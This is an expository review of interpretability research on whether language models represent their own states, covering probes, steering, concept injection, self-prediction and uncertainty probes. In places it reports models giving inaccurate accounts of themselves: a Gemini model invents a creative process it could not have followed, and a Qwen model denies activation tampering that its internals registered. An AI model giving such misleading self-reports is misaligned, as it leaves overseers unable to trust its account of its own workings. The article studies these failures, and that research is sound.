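# Do neural networks represent their own internal states? Evidence from probes, steering and circuit analysis on self-reference, uncertainty and attention

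## What researchers look for inside a network, and with which tools

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. In the process, it produces a very large set of intermediate numbers, called activations. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain a network's behaviour by its internal workings, have found that many activations carry information about the text, such as its language or sentiment. A narrower question is whether some carry information about the network itself: how uncertain it is, which part of the input it is using, or what it computed a few words earlier.

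Psychologists call the corresponding human ability introspection. According to Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026), scholars still disagree about it in people, with some tying it closely to consciousness and others calling it an illusion. Work on language models can proceed without settling that dispute. For example, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) examines whether models can report on their internal states and leaves aside whether they have subjective experience.

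### From text to prediction

Most current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. A stack of layers then updates the vectors at all positions. The running vector at each position, starting with the one looked up for the token, is called the residual stream. For example, the model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers, and its residual stream holds 4,096 numbers at every position.

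Each layer has two parts, an attention block and a feed-forward block, which the literature also calls an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Each takes the current stream as input and adds its result to it. Leaving out some rescaling steps, a layer turns the vector x into x′ as follows:

y = x + Attention(x)

x′ = y + MLP(y)

Each block only adds to the vector, so the final vector is the starting vector plus the sum of the blocks' contributions (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). Much of interpretability relies on this property because it lets researchers examine what a single component added.

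Attention moves information between positions. An attention block consists of several heads, and each head computes three smaller vectors from the stream: a query at the current position, and a key and a value at every position up to and including it. The better a key matches the query, the more weight the head gives to the value at that position. The head then adds the weighted sum of the values to the stream at the current position. Because heads can't access later positions, only the last position can draw on the entire input. A feed-forward block works on one position at a time. Its neurons respond to patterns in the vector at that position, and each active neuron adds its own vector to the stream.

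After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream at the last position into one score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. This completes one forward pass. To generate text, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the input and runs again.

The model keeps the keys and values from earlier positions in a key-value cache, so it does not recompute them for each new token. This matters for any claim about a model's access to its own past, because whatever the network computed at an earlier position can reach a later one only through the text or these stored keys and values. The cache also carries information only from lower layers to higher ones. A head in layer 20 can receive what the first 19 layers computed at an earlier token, but the final layer's output is used only to choose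 the next token.

Training sets the weights, which are the numbers in the matrices. In pretraining, developers adjust the weights so that the network predicts the next token across a huge body of text, which yields a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant with a characteristic manner, including how it talks about itself. Two assistants can share a base model and differ only in post-training. For example, Lindsey compares Anthropic's public Claude models with unreleased variants that share the same base but whose post-training discourages refusals.

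### Tools that read activations

A linear probe is a small classifier trained on a network's recorded activations. It multiplies each activation by a weight and predicts a label from the sum. To build a probe for sentiment, as Ferrando and colleagues describe it, a researcher feeds the model positive and negative sentences, records the activations at some layer, fits the weights, and tests the probe on sentences kept out of training. A simpler method uses the difference between the average activations of the two classes as the probe's direction. Neither method changes the network. A high score means that a linear classifier can extract the label from the activations, but the network itself may not use it. The probe may even have learned the task independently, so careful researchers compare it with a probe trained on random labels.

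The logit lens, which a pseudonymous blogger introduced in 2020, needs no training. It applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers. The output is a list of the words that score highest at that point. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of multilingual models in which this list was in English at the middle layers, even though the task was in another language, and switched to the target language only near the end. The lens assumes that intermediate vectors use the same coordinates as final ones. Where they do not, it can produce nonsense, so an unhelpful list is weak evidence that the information is missing.

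A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, apparently because networks fit more concepts into a vector than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to separate these concepts. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. Its training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total weight of the active features. Zhang and colleagues give the typical dictionary size as 16 to 128 times the width of the residual stream, or about 65,000 to 524,000 features for a stream of 4,096 numbers. Researchers label one such feature a food feature because multiplying its direction by the unembedding matrix gives high scores to the tokens "Food" and "food". A transcoder is similar, but it predicts a feed-forward block's output from its input.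 With both tools, the labels are human guesses and the reconstruction leaves some of the activation unexplained.

### Tools that change activations

The remaining tools change the network's computation during a run but not its weights, so the effect ends with the run. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes them as tests of whether an internal variable is necessary, sufficient or causally relevant for some behaviour, but only on the kind of input tested.

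A steering vector is a direction that the experimenter adds to the residual stream, so that x becomes x + αv, where v stands for a concept and α sets the strength. Researchers usually obtain v by subtracting the average activation over prompts that do not show the concept from the average over prompts that do. Ferrando and colleagues cite an experiment in which subtracting multiples of a sentiment direction was enough to make a model produce text of the opposite tone. In concept injection, the method behind many recent claims about introspection, the experimenter adds a steering vector in the same way and then asks the model whether it notices anything.

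Activation patching copies activations from one run of a network into another. Zhang and colleagues illustrate it with a 2022 experiment by Meng and colleagues on the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle. Meng and colleagues first ran the prompt normally and stored the activations. They then ran it again with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", which lowered the probability of "Seattle". They repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring one stored activation at one layer and position, and measured how much of the lost probability came back. Recovery was large in early feed-forward blocks at the "Space Needle" tokens and in later attention blocks at the final token. This suggests that the network retrieves the fact at the name, then moves it to the final token, where it makes the prediction.

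Ablation removes a neuron, a head or a direction by setting it to zero or to its average value, and the experimenter observes which behaviour suffers. Zhang and colleagues report that in one multilingual model, zeroing a set of neurons that were active mainly for Chinese made the model answer in English. Ferrando and colleagues point out that ablation can exaggerate or hide a component's role. It may exaggerate the role because the altered vector may be unlike any that occurs in normal operation, and it can hide the role because later components sometimes compensate for the loss.

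### Present, used, or represented as the network's own

Researchers can use these tools to support three claims of very different strength: that the activations contain information about an internal state, that the network uses this information, and that the network represents the state as its own. The differences are clear when a model is about to answer a question whose answer it has not learned.

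Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, recorded activations at the last token of factual questions, before the model began to answer. They built a probe by taking the difference between the average activations for questions the model went on to answer correctly and the average for the rest. They scored the probe on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 means that it ranks every question with a right answer above every question with a wrong one. For Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, the probe scored 0.826 on a large set of trivia questions. The model's activations therefore contain information about whether its answer will be right before it starts answering.

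It is less clear from the same data whether the network uses this signal. Some models replied "I don't know" to certain questions although the prompt pressed for an answer, and those questions were at the lowest end of the probe's scale. That is consistent with a network that abstains because the signal is low, but low scores also occurred with plain errors. Among the lowest-scoring questions that Mistral 7B, a smaller model, failed, it abstained on the birth year of Victoria, a German royal born in 1840, but output 1972 for Yokozuna, a wrestler born in 1966. The correlation could also have a common cause, since an unfamiliar name might lower the score and separately make "I don't know" more likely. To show that the network uses the signal, an experimenter has to change the signal and observe a change in the output. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did not do this, though they cite earlier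 work that found directions with a causal effect on whether a model declines to answer.

Even if such an intervention succeeds, the signal might still mean "this wrestler is obscure", which is a fact about the question. Researchers call an internal state that carries information about the input or the task a first-order representation. A second-order representation is about another state of the same system. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) gives the example "my answer was produced by guessing". Either kind could have a low value on the same questions and lead to the same "I don't know".

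Part of the probe's success seems to come from the questions themselves. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict Llama's right and wrong answers from only a numerical summary of each question's text, produced by an unrelated model. It scored 0.759 on the trivia set. When both methods were then applied to questions about which country a city is in, the classifier scored 0.672 and the probe 0.880, so Llama's activations evidently contain useful information that the summary lacks. That information need not be second-order, since it could be the strength of the association between a city and a country, which the network must use to answer anyway.

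Singh and colleagues point out that a model classifying the sentiment of a review uses its hidden activations, yet nobody concludes that it is introspecting on its sentiment representations. A state can vary with another state without being about it. They take their standard for introspection from programming, where an ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a "reflective" one can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. A transformer always uses its internal values, but accurate output alone does not show that it can obtain and act on descriptions of them. A crude rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a vector grew too long could also be right most of the time. This standard seems demanding, and much of the disagreement in the field is over whether a claim of introspection has to meet it.

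### Why asking the model is not enough

Researchers can't rely on asking a model whether it is guessing, though that would be far easier, because pretraining text is full of people describing their doubts, memories and trains of thought. A network that predicts such text well can produce more of it on request. Lindsey calls this material a playbook for acting like an introspective agent, available to a model whether or not it is one. Even a true statement proves little, since an assistant may have learned in training to describe itself as a transformer-based language model, without any computation that examines its own structure.

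A model's denials are also weak evidence about its internal states. Post-training shapes what an assistant says about itself. Lindsey found that some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in introspective exercises, and that variants with the same base model but fewer refusals did better. *Latent Introspection* (Kulveit, 2026) reports that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters denied that anyone had tampered with its activations, even though the logit lens showed signs in the residual stream that it had detected the tampering. Those signs weakened in the final layers.

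Stated confidence has a similar weakness. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B for the percentage chance that it would be right, its answers scored 0.580 on the trivia questions, compared with 0.826 for the probe. On simple arithmetic, the stated figures did better, scoring 0.913 to the probe's 0.835. Stated confidence is therefore sometimes the better predictor of whether a model will be right, but researchers need an independent measurement to find out when.

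People also invent explanations for their own behaviour and believe them, as psychologists have documented since the 1970s. With a neural network, however, an experimenter can record the internal state that a report is supposed to describe, change that state, and check whether the report changes too.

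## What would count as evidence that a model represents its own states

A model may not be introspecting even if its report changes when an experimenter changes an internal state. Researchers disagree about what else an experiment has to show. Lindsey sets four criteria. The report must be accurate, and it must causally depend on the state it describes (grounding). That influence must run inside the network, not through text the model has already written (internality). The report must also derive from an internal representation of the state, and not simply turn the state into words (metacognitive representation). Other researchers require less or something different, so an experiment can meet one standard but not another.

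### Accurate reports with the wrong cause

Many self-reports fail as evidence simply because they are inaccurate. Models claim knowledge they lack, deny knowledge they have, and misdescribe how they calculate. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. Other parts of the account were closer to the truth. For example, it mentioned a rhyme scheme of paired lines, and the early rhymes probably did influence the later ones. Comșa and Shanahan still do not accept the account as introspection, because human writers describe their work in the same way and imitation is by far the most likely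 explanation.

An accurate report can therefore lack grounding, as when an assistant calls itself a transformer because it learned the phrase in training. Morris and Plunkett, in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, point out a gap in the usual test for grounding, which is to change the state and watch the report. The experimenter hopes for the following chain of causes:

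intervention → internal state → report

But the intervention may have two separate effects:

internal state ← intervention → report

The report is accurate in both cases. In the second, however, undoing the change to the state alone would not change the report. Morris and Plunkett call this causal bypassing. For example, a model fine-tuned (trained further on a small set of examples) to make risky choices might then describe itself as risk-seeking. The fine-tuning may have changed its preferences and, separately, stored the fact "I am risk-seeking". In that case, the model would keep reporting the preferences even if they disappeared. Similarly, a hint in a prompt can influence a model's answer and also make the model mention the hint, without the first effect causing the second.

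Even careful experiments are open to this objection. Singh and colleagues single out a 2025 study by Plunkett and colleagues as the best-controlled positive result in the field. Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to choose between products, such as condos or refrigerators, on behalf of 100 imaginary people. Each person was assigned random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes of the product. The models saw example choices but never the weights. When asked in separate conversations how heavily they weighted each attribute, the models gave answers that correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that drove their choices. Reports from models without the fine-tuning barely correlated with those weights (0.10 and −0.01), so common sense about what buyers want does not explain the result. But Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the fine-tuning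 could have stored facts about the preferences alongside the preferences themselves.

To rule out bypassing, an experimenter needs an intervention that could not plausibly produce the right report by any other route. Morris and Plunkett first thought that only Lindsey's concept injection experiment met this condition. A vector for text in capital letters is unrelated to the idea of an injection, so it seemed unable to directly make the model report an injection. Naming the injected concept is weaker evidence, because a vector for "bread" may simply make the model talk about bread.

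A commenter called Derek then pointed out that a model might also pass the detection test without detecting anything. An injected vector might incline the model to mention a concept, and the model might say "yes, I detect a thought" only because that is a natural way to bring the concept up. Morris and Plunkett added a note to their post conceding that detection might not avoid the problem. Lindsey responded with a new prompt that asked the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so that either answer let it mention the injected concept. The results were similar, which makes Derek's explanation less likely, though "yes" might still be the more natural way to introduce the concept.

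### Inferring a state from the text

A model can also learn about its own state by reading what it has written. Lindsey mentions a model that infers from its odd earlier replies that a user has got around its safety training, and another that recognises, after writing a few sentences, that steering has made it obsessed with a concept. These reports are accurate and causally depend on the state, but they fail the internality criterion because anyone reading the conversation could reach the same conclusion.

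Comșa and Shanahan don't require internality. On their "lightweight" definition, a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links the two. Their example is temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software around a network picks the next token. If z_i is the network's score for token i and T is the temperature, the probability of picking that token is

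p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A low T concentrates probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and raising it gives unlikely tokens a greater chance of being chosen, which makes the text stranger.

Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini 1.0 Pro to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered "low", explaining that the sentence was simple and factual. At 1.5, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "high". Comșa and Shanahan focus on the clear causal chain, in which the temperature shapes the sentence and the model infers the temperature from the sentence. They did not set out to measure accuracy, and the answers were not always right. They add that a model could do this reasoning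 in a hidden monologue before it replies. That would make no difference under Lindsey's criterion, because a hidden monologue is still text that the model has sampled.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, argue that this definition is too broad. If an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake, the person can report a fever accurately, and the fever caused the report, but few people would call that introspection. Song and colleagues propose that a system introspects only if it gets information about its internal states by a process more reliable than any that a third party with no special knowledge of the situation could use with the same amount of computation or less. This is a version of privileged access, the old idea that people can learn about their own minds in a way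 that others can't.

They then tested the temperature example with two GPT and two Gemini models. In the first study, each model wrote a factual, "crazy" or ordinary sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game World of Warcraft) and judged its own temperature. The settings ran from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, with three runs for each prompt. The models nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the actual setting. In the second study, the models also judged other models' temperatures, given a sentence the other model had written and the kind of request behind it. They judged their own temperature no better than another model's, and did no better than chance on either.

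These results undermine temperature as an example of introspection, but they are weaker evidence about other internal states. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs*, an essay on the recent experiments, points out that temperature lies outside the network. To detect it by looking inward, a model would have to compare the probabilities it computed earlier with the tokens the software then picked. Since those probabilities never reach later positions, the model would have to rely on any approximations its upper layers had stored. A model could fail at this and still have access to states that the network computes and stores.

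### Predicting one's own behaviour

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tests for privileged access by comparing two models. It defines a model M1 as knowing a fact by introspection if M1 reports the fact correctly and a stronger model M2, given M1's training data and the same question, does not. A fact about how M1 would answer some unusual question might pass this test, but the second digit of 9 × 4 fails because many models can work it out.

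Binder and colleagues gave a model a prompt inside a hypothetical question and asked it to predict a property of its own answer without reasoning in writing first. The property might be the answer's second character, or whether the model would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. They then ran the prompt itself in a separate conversation to get the model's actual answer. Before fine-tuning, models were about as accurate as always guessing the most common answer, so the researchers fine-tuned each one on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. GPT-4o's accuracy on unfamiliar sets of prompts rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

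They also fine-tuned other models on the same kind of examples, so that M2 learned to predict M1. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, reached 31.8% after training on Llama's behaviour. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. If one model were simply better at prediction, it would have been more accurate at predicting both. A shortage of examples doesn't explain GPT-4o's lower accuracy on Llama, which levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

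Binder and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had been trained to predict its own behaviour, then changed that behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The new training examples included no hypothetical questions about what the model would do. Afterwards, the model's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If the model had relied on a stored description of its old self, its predictions would have matched the old behaviour more often than the new.

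However, the advantage was narrow. Models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they had to predict something about a long response, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. GPT-4o was slightly better than Llama itself at predicting whether Llama would change its answer under pressure from a user (76.5% to 74.5%). Training on self-prediction also did not consistently improve performance on most other tests of self-knowledge. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues have since found that frontier models predict their own behaviour better than comparable models do, and trace the ability to a mechanism in attention that emerges without explicit training.

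Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. Given the start of a sentence about a mountain, a model may compute "Fuji" in its middle layers and extract the second letter, "u", in later ones. This would explain the failures with long answers, which don't fit into a single forward pass. But in the discussion of *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, their summary of the work, a critic objected that fine-tuning may have taught the model to ignore the words "if you were asked". The model would then just be answering a two-step question, like naming the mother of the 42nd US president without writing "Bill Clinton" first. M1 would predict its own answers better than M2 does because it is more likely to give those answers. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* gives a similar example, in which a person asked how they would answer a question about Lincoln only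 has to think about Lincoln.

Binder and colleagues reply that even minimal self-simulation can teach a model something about itself. A person who imagines standing at the lever in the trolley problem may learn that they would pull it. That seems right when the answer depends on the model's own dispositions, as with the wealth-seeking questions. But the knowledge then comes from running a process and looking at the result. Singh and colleagues conclude that self-simulation gives a model privileged access without requiring it to represent any of its own states.

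### What an outsider can recover from the input

Singh and colleagues ask an experiment to meet two conditions: privileged access and second-order computation. An earlier version of their paper expresses the first in the language of information theory. Let t be the text about which the model has to report, h(t) the activations it produces while reading the text, and y(t) the correct label, which the experimenter derives from the activations by some rule g:

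y(t) = g(h(t))

Write H(t) for the uncertainty about which text will come up, and I(a; b) for the amount by which learning a reduces uncertainty about b. The activations are a fixed function of the text and the weights, and processing cannot add information about the text, so

I(t; y(t)) ≤ I(t; h(t)) ≤ H(t)

The activations therefore cannot reveal hidden facts about the text, but they can carry information about how this particular network processes it. On this account, a task tests privileged access only if the labels are hard to predict from the text (I(t; y(t)) is low) but easy to predict from the activations (I(h(t); y(t)) is high).

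No task could meet this condition if it is taken literally. With fixed weights and a fixed rule g, the text completely determines the label, so both quantities equal the full uncertainty about the label. The condition makes sense only for an observer who lacks the weights or has limited computing power, which brings it close to Song and colleagues' definition. The August 2026 revision, citing Song and colleagues, states the condition in words, requiring that the labels depend on features of the activations that cannot be recovered from the input alone. In practice, researchers train a simple classifier on the input and check whether it does as well as the model, as Singh and colleagues did for tasks in which models predict labels made from their own activations.

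A task can pass this test and still require no more introspection than classifying the sentiment of a review. The label may seem private only because outsiders cannot see the model's activations.

### When a state is about another state

Lindsey's fourth criterion and Singh and colleagues' second condition both address this problem. Lindsey imagines asking a model what it is thinking about while stimulating neurons that make it more likely to say "love". The model might begin "I am thinking about", as it would without the stimulation, and then say "love" because of the stimulation. The report would be accurate, grounded and internal, but nothing in the network would have represented the fact that it was thinking about love before it produced that word.

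Lindsey did not demonstrate metacognitive representations directly and calls this an important limitation. Lindsey instead injected concepts into the model and asked whether it noticed an unexpected thought. A push towards "love" does not by itself produce a "yes", so a model that says "yes" after an injection and "no" otherwise must have computed something further about its state. This could be only that something does not fit the context.

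Singh and colleagues think this further step could still be a feature that works only as an alarm, like their rule that reacts to an overlong vector. They compare such a feature to a bimetallic strip, which bends with the temperature. Calling the strip a representation of temperature explains little unless some larger system uses it as a stand-in for temperature. They list three kinds of evidence that would strengthen the case for representation without proving it. A feature that represents "my processing is abnormal" should respond to various kinds of abnormality. The network should use it as information about its own processing, for instance to express less confidence. The feature should also be separable from the cue that triggers it. If it supposedly represents an injection, researchers should test it on large activations without an injection and on injections that leave the activation's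 size unchanged.

In the revision, Singh and colleagues also no longer treat the ability to tell an injection from a manipulation of the prompt as a minimal requirement for second-order processing. They now accept that a genuine monitor might represent what a state contains without registering where it came from, and that a simple detector might recognise the signature of an injection. The confusion between injections and prompts that they observed in their experiments is therefore evidence that a model's reports do not track injections as such, but it does not rule out another kind of second-order representation.

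A model's representation may also describe a character it is predicting rather than the model itself. A language model spends most of its training predicting text by other authors, and it can use a single description of Spider-Man to predict what he would say about his values and how he would act on them. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* suggests that a fine-tuned model might use a description such as "the assistant likes risks" in the same way, both to make choices and to describe itself. This differs from causal bypassing, because removing the description would change both the choices and the report. The report would be grounded, but the network would produce it without examining its own processing.

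### Does introspection need a mechanism of its own?

Philosophers who study human introspection fall into two camps, which would judge these experiments differently. On the stronger view, introspection involves a second-order representation. Singh and colleagues trace this view to Armstrong's *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968) and Lycan's *Consciousness and Experience* (1996), which describe an inner sense that scans mental states. Rosenthal's *Consciousness and Mind* (2005) replaces the scanning with thoughts about one's own mental states, and Nichols and Stich's *Mindreading* (2003) proposes a dedicated monitoring mechanism.

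The rival view is that people know their own minds in much the same way as they know other people's. Psychological work by Nisbett and Wilson (1977) and Gopnik (1993) cast doubt on direct access, and Carruthers develops an inferential account in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011). Byrne's *Transparency and Self-Knowledge* (2018) describes an outward-directed procedure in which you find out whether you believe something by considering whether it is true. Self-simulation looks much like Byrne's procedure. A model that infers its temperature from its prose is close to what Gopnik and Carruthers describe, and Comșa and Shanahan adopt their own definition with such accounts in mind. Zakharova replies in *Missing the Subject* (2025) that lightweight accounts leave out what is essential to genuine introspection.

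Part of the dispute is over terminology. Singh and colleagues direct their criticism at the inner-sense family of views, admit that the inferential view is easier to satisfy, and do not accuse the researchers they criticise of claiming more than a functional ability. For many practical purposes, a grounded, internal report would be enough. An engineer can use a reliable warning that something has altered a model's activations, even if philosophers disagree about what to call it. Morris and Plunkett value grounding because stored self-knowledge may fail in situations that training did not cover, whereas a report that depends on the current state could stay accurate.

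It is harder to show that the network represents its own states. A grounded, internal report is not enough, since the alarm could produce one. The network must have a state with the right content and a role in later processing. Ordinary layers could contain such a state, so a separate mechanism is not required. Singh and colleagues treat separability as a practical sign of such a state, not as part of its definition, because some second-order theories do not require it. This sign is useful in people. Two people can perform a task equally well while only one has a good sense of when they are wrong, and disturbing prefrontal areas can impair confidence judgements without impairing performance. In a network, the corresponding evidence would be an ablation that damages the reports but not the behaviour they describe.

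## Probes that read uncertainty from activations

Before researchers can ablate a signal of uncertainty, they have to find it, usually by training a probe to predict from a model's activations whether its answer to a question will be right. These probes often work, but a probe can do well just by recognising hard questions. Much of the work since 2025 is an attempt to measure how much of the probes' success this explains.

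### Building and scoring a probe

A researcher first runs a model on a large set of questions and marks each answer right or wrong. The researcher then chooses a layer and a token position, usually the last token of the question or of the answer, and records the activation there for every question. The most common probe is logistic regression, which converts an activation a into a probability p that the answer is right:

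z = (a − μ) / s

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · z + b)))

Here μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of each number in the activation across the training questions. Training chooses the weights w and the constant b to make p high for right answers and low for wrong ones, usually with a penalty for large weights. The difference-of-means probe that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used is simpler and worked reliably with only 160 trivia questions. With 2,560, it did as well as with all 48,540.

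The researcher then tests the probe on questions kept out of training, a separation that is easy to get wrong. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) reports that a random split had inflated earlier results on the same model by putting examples from the same source item in both the training and test sets. Labels can also be misleading. With a 224-token limit on answers to grade-school maths problems, 60.6% counted as correct. With a 448-token limit, 94.2% of the readable answers counted as correct. A probe trained on the first set of labels would partly have predicted which answers the limit cut off.

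Accuracy, the share of outcomes that a probe predicts correctly, means little without the base rate. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, a rule that always predicts success is 90% accurate. Most studies therefore report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Always predicting success gives an AUROC of 0.5, while the trivia probe for Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.826.

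AUROC measures ranking, but not whether the probabilities themselves are accurate. For that, researchers use the expected calibration error. They sort the predictions into bins, typically ten, and compare the average predicted probability in each bin (conf) with the share of answers that were right (acc):

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |acc_b − conf_b|

Bin b holds n_b of the N predictions. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) gives a calibration error of 0.05 as the usual upper limit for good calibration. A probe can do well on one measure and fail on the other. For example, if a model is right 70% of the time, a probe that assigned 70% to every question would have no calibration error, but it could not distinguish the questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong.

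Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 test questions right, and a probe on its activations correctly predicts whether each answer is right in 780 cases. The probe is 78% accurate, eight points better than always predicting success. But a classifier that sees only each question's length and topic is 75% accurate, so five of those eight points can be gained without the activations. The other three, or 30 questions, might come from an internal signal.

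Even the three-point difference is uncertain. If the probe is right and the classifier wrong on 165 questions, and the reverse is true on 135, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.4 to 6.4 points, which includes zero. A better classifier, such as one that accounted for how obscure the names in the questions are, might also close the gap.

### Four things a probe might be reading

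"Uncertainty" can refer to several quantities. The easiest to compute is the entropy of the next-token distribution, where p(v) is the probability of token v:

H = −Σ_v p(v) log p(v)

The entropy of the next-token distribution is zero when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out. However, it mixes uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about the wording. For example, a model may put nearly all its probability on Paris as the capital of France but still split that probability between the wordings "Paris" and "It's Paris".

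Semantic entropy avoids this problem by measuring disagreement in meaning. The researcher samples several answers, often ten, and uses another language model to group those that imply each other. The researcher then computes the entropy from the share of answers in each group. If all ten answers name Paris, the semantic entropy is zero, however the model phrases them. If five name Naples, three Rome and two Berlin, it is about 1.03.

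A model can also give the same wrong answer every time. In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) describe a small Qwen model whose sampled answers to a maths question all gave the same wrong result, even though its activation lay near a direction associated with uncertainty. They therefore distinguish uncertainty, the spread of a model's predictions, from confidence, its belief that a prediction is correct. Only confidence can be checked against a true answer.

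The fourth quantity is difficulty, which depends on who is answering. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, used about 4,000 problems from American school mathematics competitions, with difficulty ratings based on students' results. They trained one set of probes to predict these ratings and another to predict how often the model would succeed over repeated attempts. Across two Qwen models and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, predictions from the first set of probes had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 with the human ratings, while those from the second had rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's success rate. Noise may explain part of the gap, since they estimated GPT-OSS's success rate from just five attempts per problem. But the correlation was still only 0.64 for the Qwen models, which had 50 attempts per problem.

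*LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) found a similar gap, with correlations of up to 0.88 for human ratings of competition problems and 0.58 for ratings of grade-school problems based on other language models' attempts. Activations seem to carry clearer information about how hard people find a problem than about how well the model will do on it, and a correctness probe could use either kind of information.

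### From P(IK) to semantic entropy probes

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic did much of the early work in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. The predictions were good on familiar kinds of task and partly carried over to new ones, where they were poorly calibrated. P(IK) also rose when the prompt contained relevant source material.

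In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict whether the semantic entropy of a model's answers is high or low, which requires no answer key. They tested several Llama models, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini on four question sets. For short answers, the probes scored between 0.7 and 0.95 on activations from the end of the answer, and slightly lower on activations from the last token of the question.

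Kossen and colleagues then used these probes to predict wrong answers on question sets not used in training. On average, the semantic entropy probes scored 2 to 11 points higher (on a scale of 100) than probes trained on correctness, depending on the model and answer length. Their explanation is that the spread of a model's answers is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on the outside world.

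Semantic entropy probes can also rely on shortcuts. On BioASQ, a biomedical question set, Llama 2 7B's probe scored very highly even in early layers. Kossen and colleagues think it was detecting yes-or-no questions, which tend to have low semantic entropy because they allow few different answers. In another test, they gave the same model a passage containing the answer to each trivia question. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although the probe had not been trained on such passages. A probe that recognised only the type of question could not have tracked this change, but this one may have responded to the presence of helpful text in the prompt rather than to the model's uncertainty.

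### Predicting success before the answer

A probe applied after a model has written an answer may only be picking up information already in the answer. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that ten features of the visible answer text did as well as or better than probes on activations in the usual setting. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) found that adding activations to information from the output raised the AUROC slightly, by 0.0016 to 0.0040 on a task about whether identifiers existed and by 0.0289 to 0.0596 on multiple-choice questions.

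Tests at the last token of the question avoid this problem. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested six models this way, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. On trivia, a classifier given only a numerical summary of the question beat the probe for every model except Llama 3.3 70B. When they applied the same probes and classifiers to questions about cities, the probes did better for all six models. The classifiers had apparently learned which kinds of trivia question a model gets wrong, which helped less outside trivia. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the probes scored between 0.499 and 0.601, close to chance.

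Lugoloobi and colleagues trained their probes directly on maths and programming problems and got better results. For a Qwen maths model with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe scored an average of 0.84 across three maths sets, compared with 0.64 for a classifier based on the question's words and 0.61 for question length. The advantage was smaller for programming. The probe scored 0.91 and the word classifier 0.86 on one Qwen model, but on a DeepSeek reasoning model the probe scored lower, at 0.81 compared with 0.83.

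Longer reasoning made success harder to predict with a linear probe. When Lugoloobi and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort from low to high, its maths accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the probe's score fell from 0.78 to 0.64. This may be because the outcome depends on steps the model has not yet taken when it finishes reading the question. But a small neural network used as a probe still scored 0.76, so some of the information may have remained in a form that a linear probe cannot extract.

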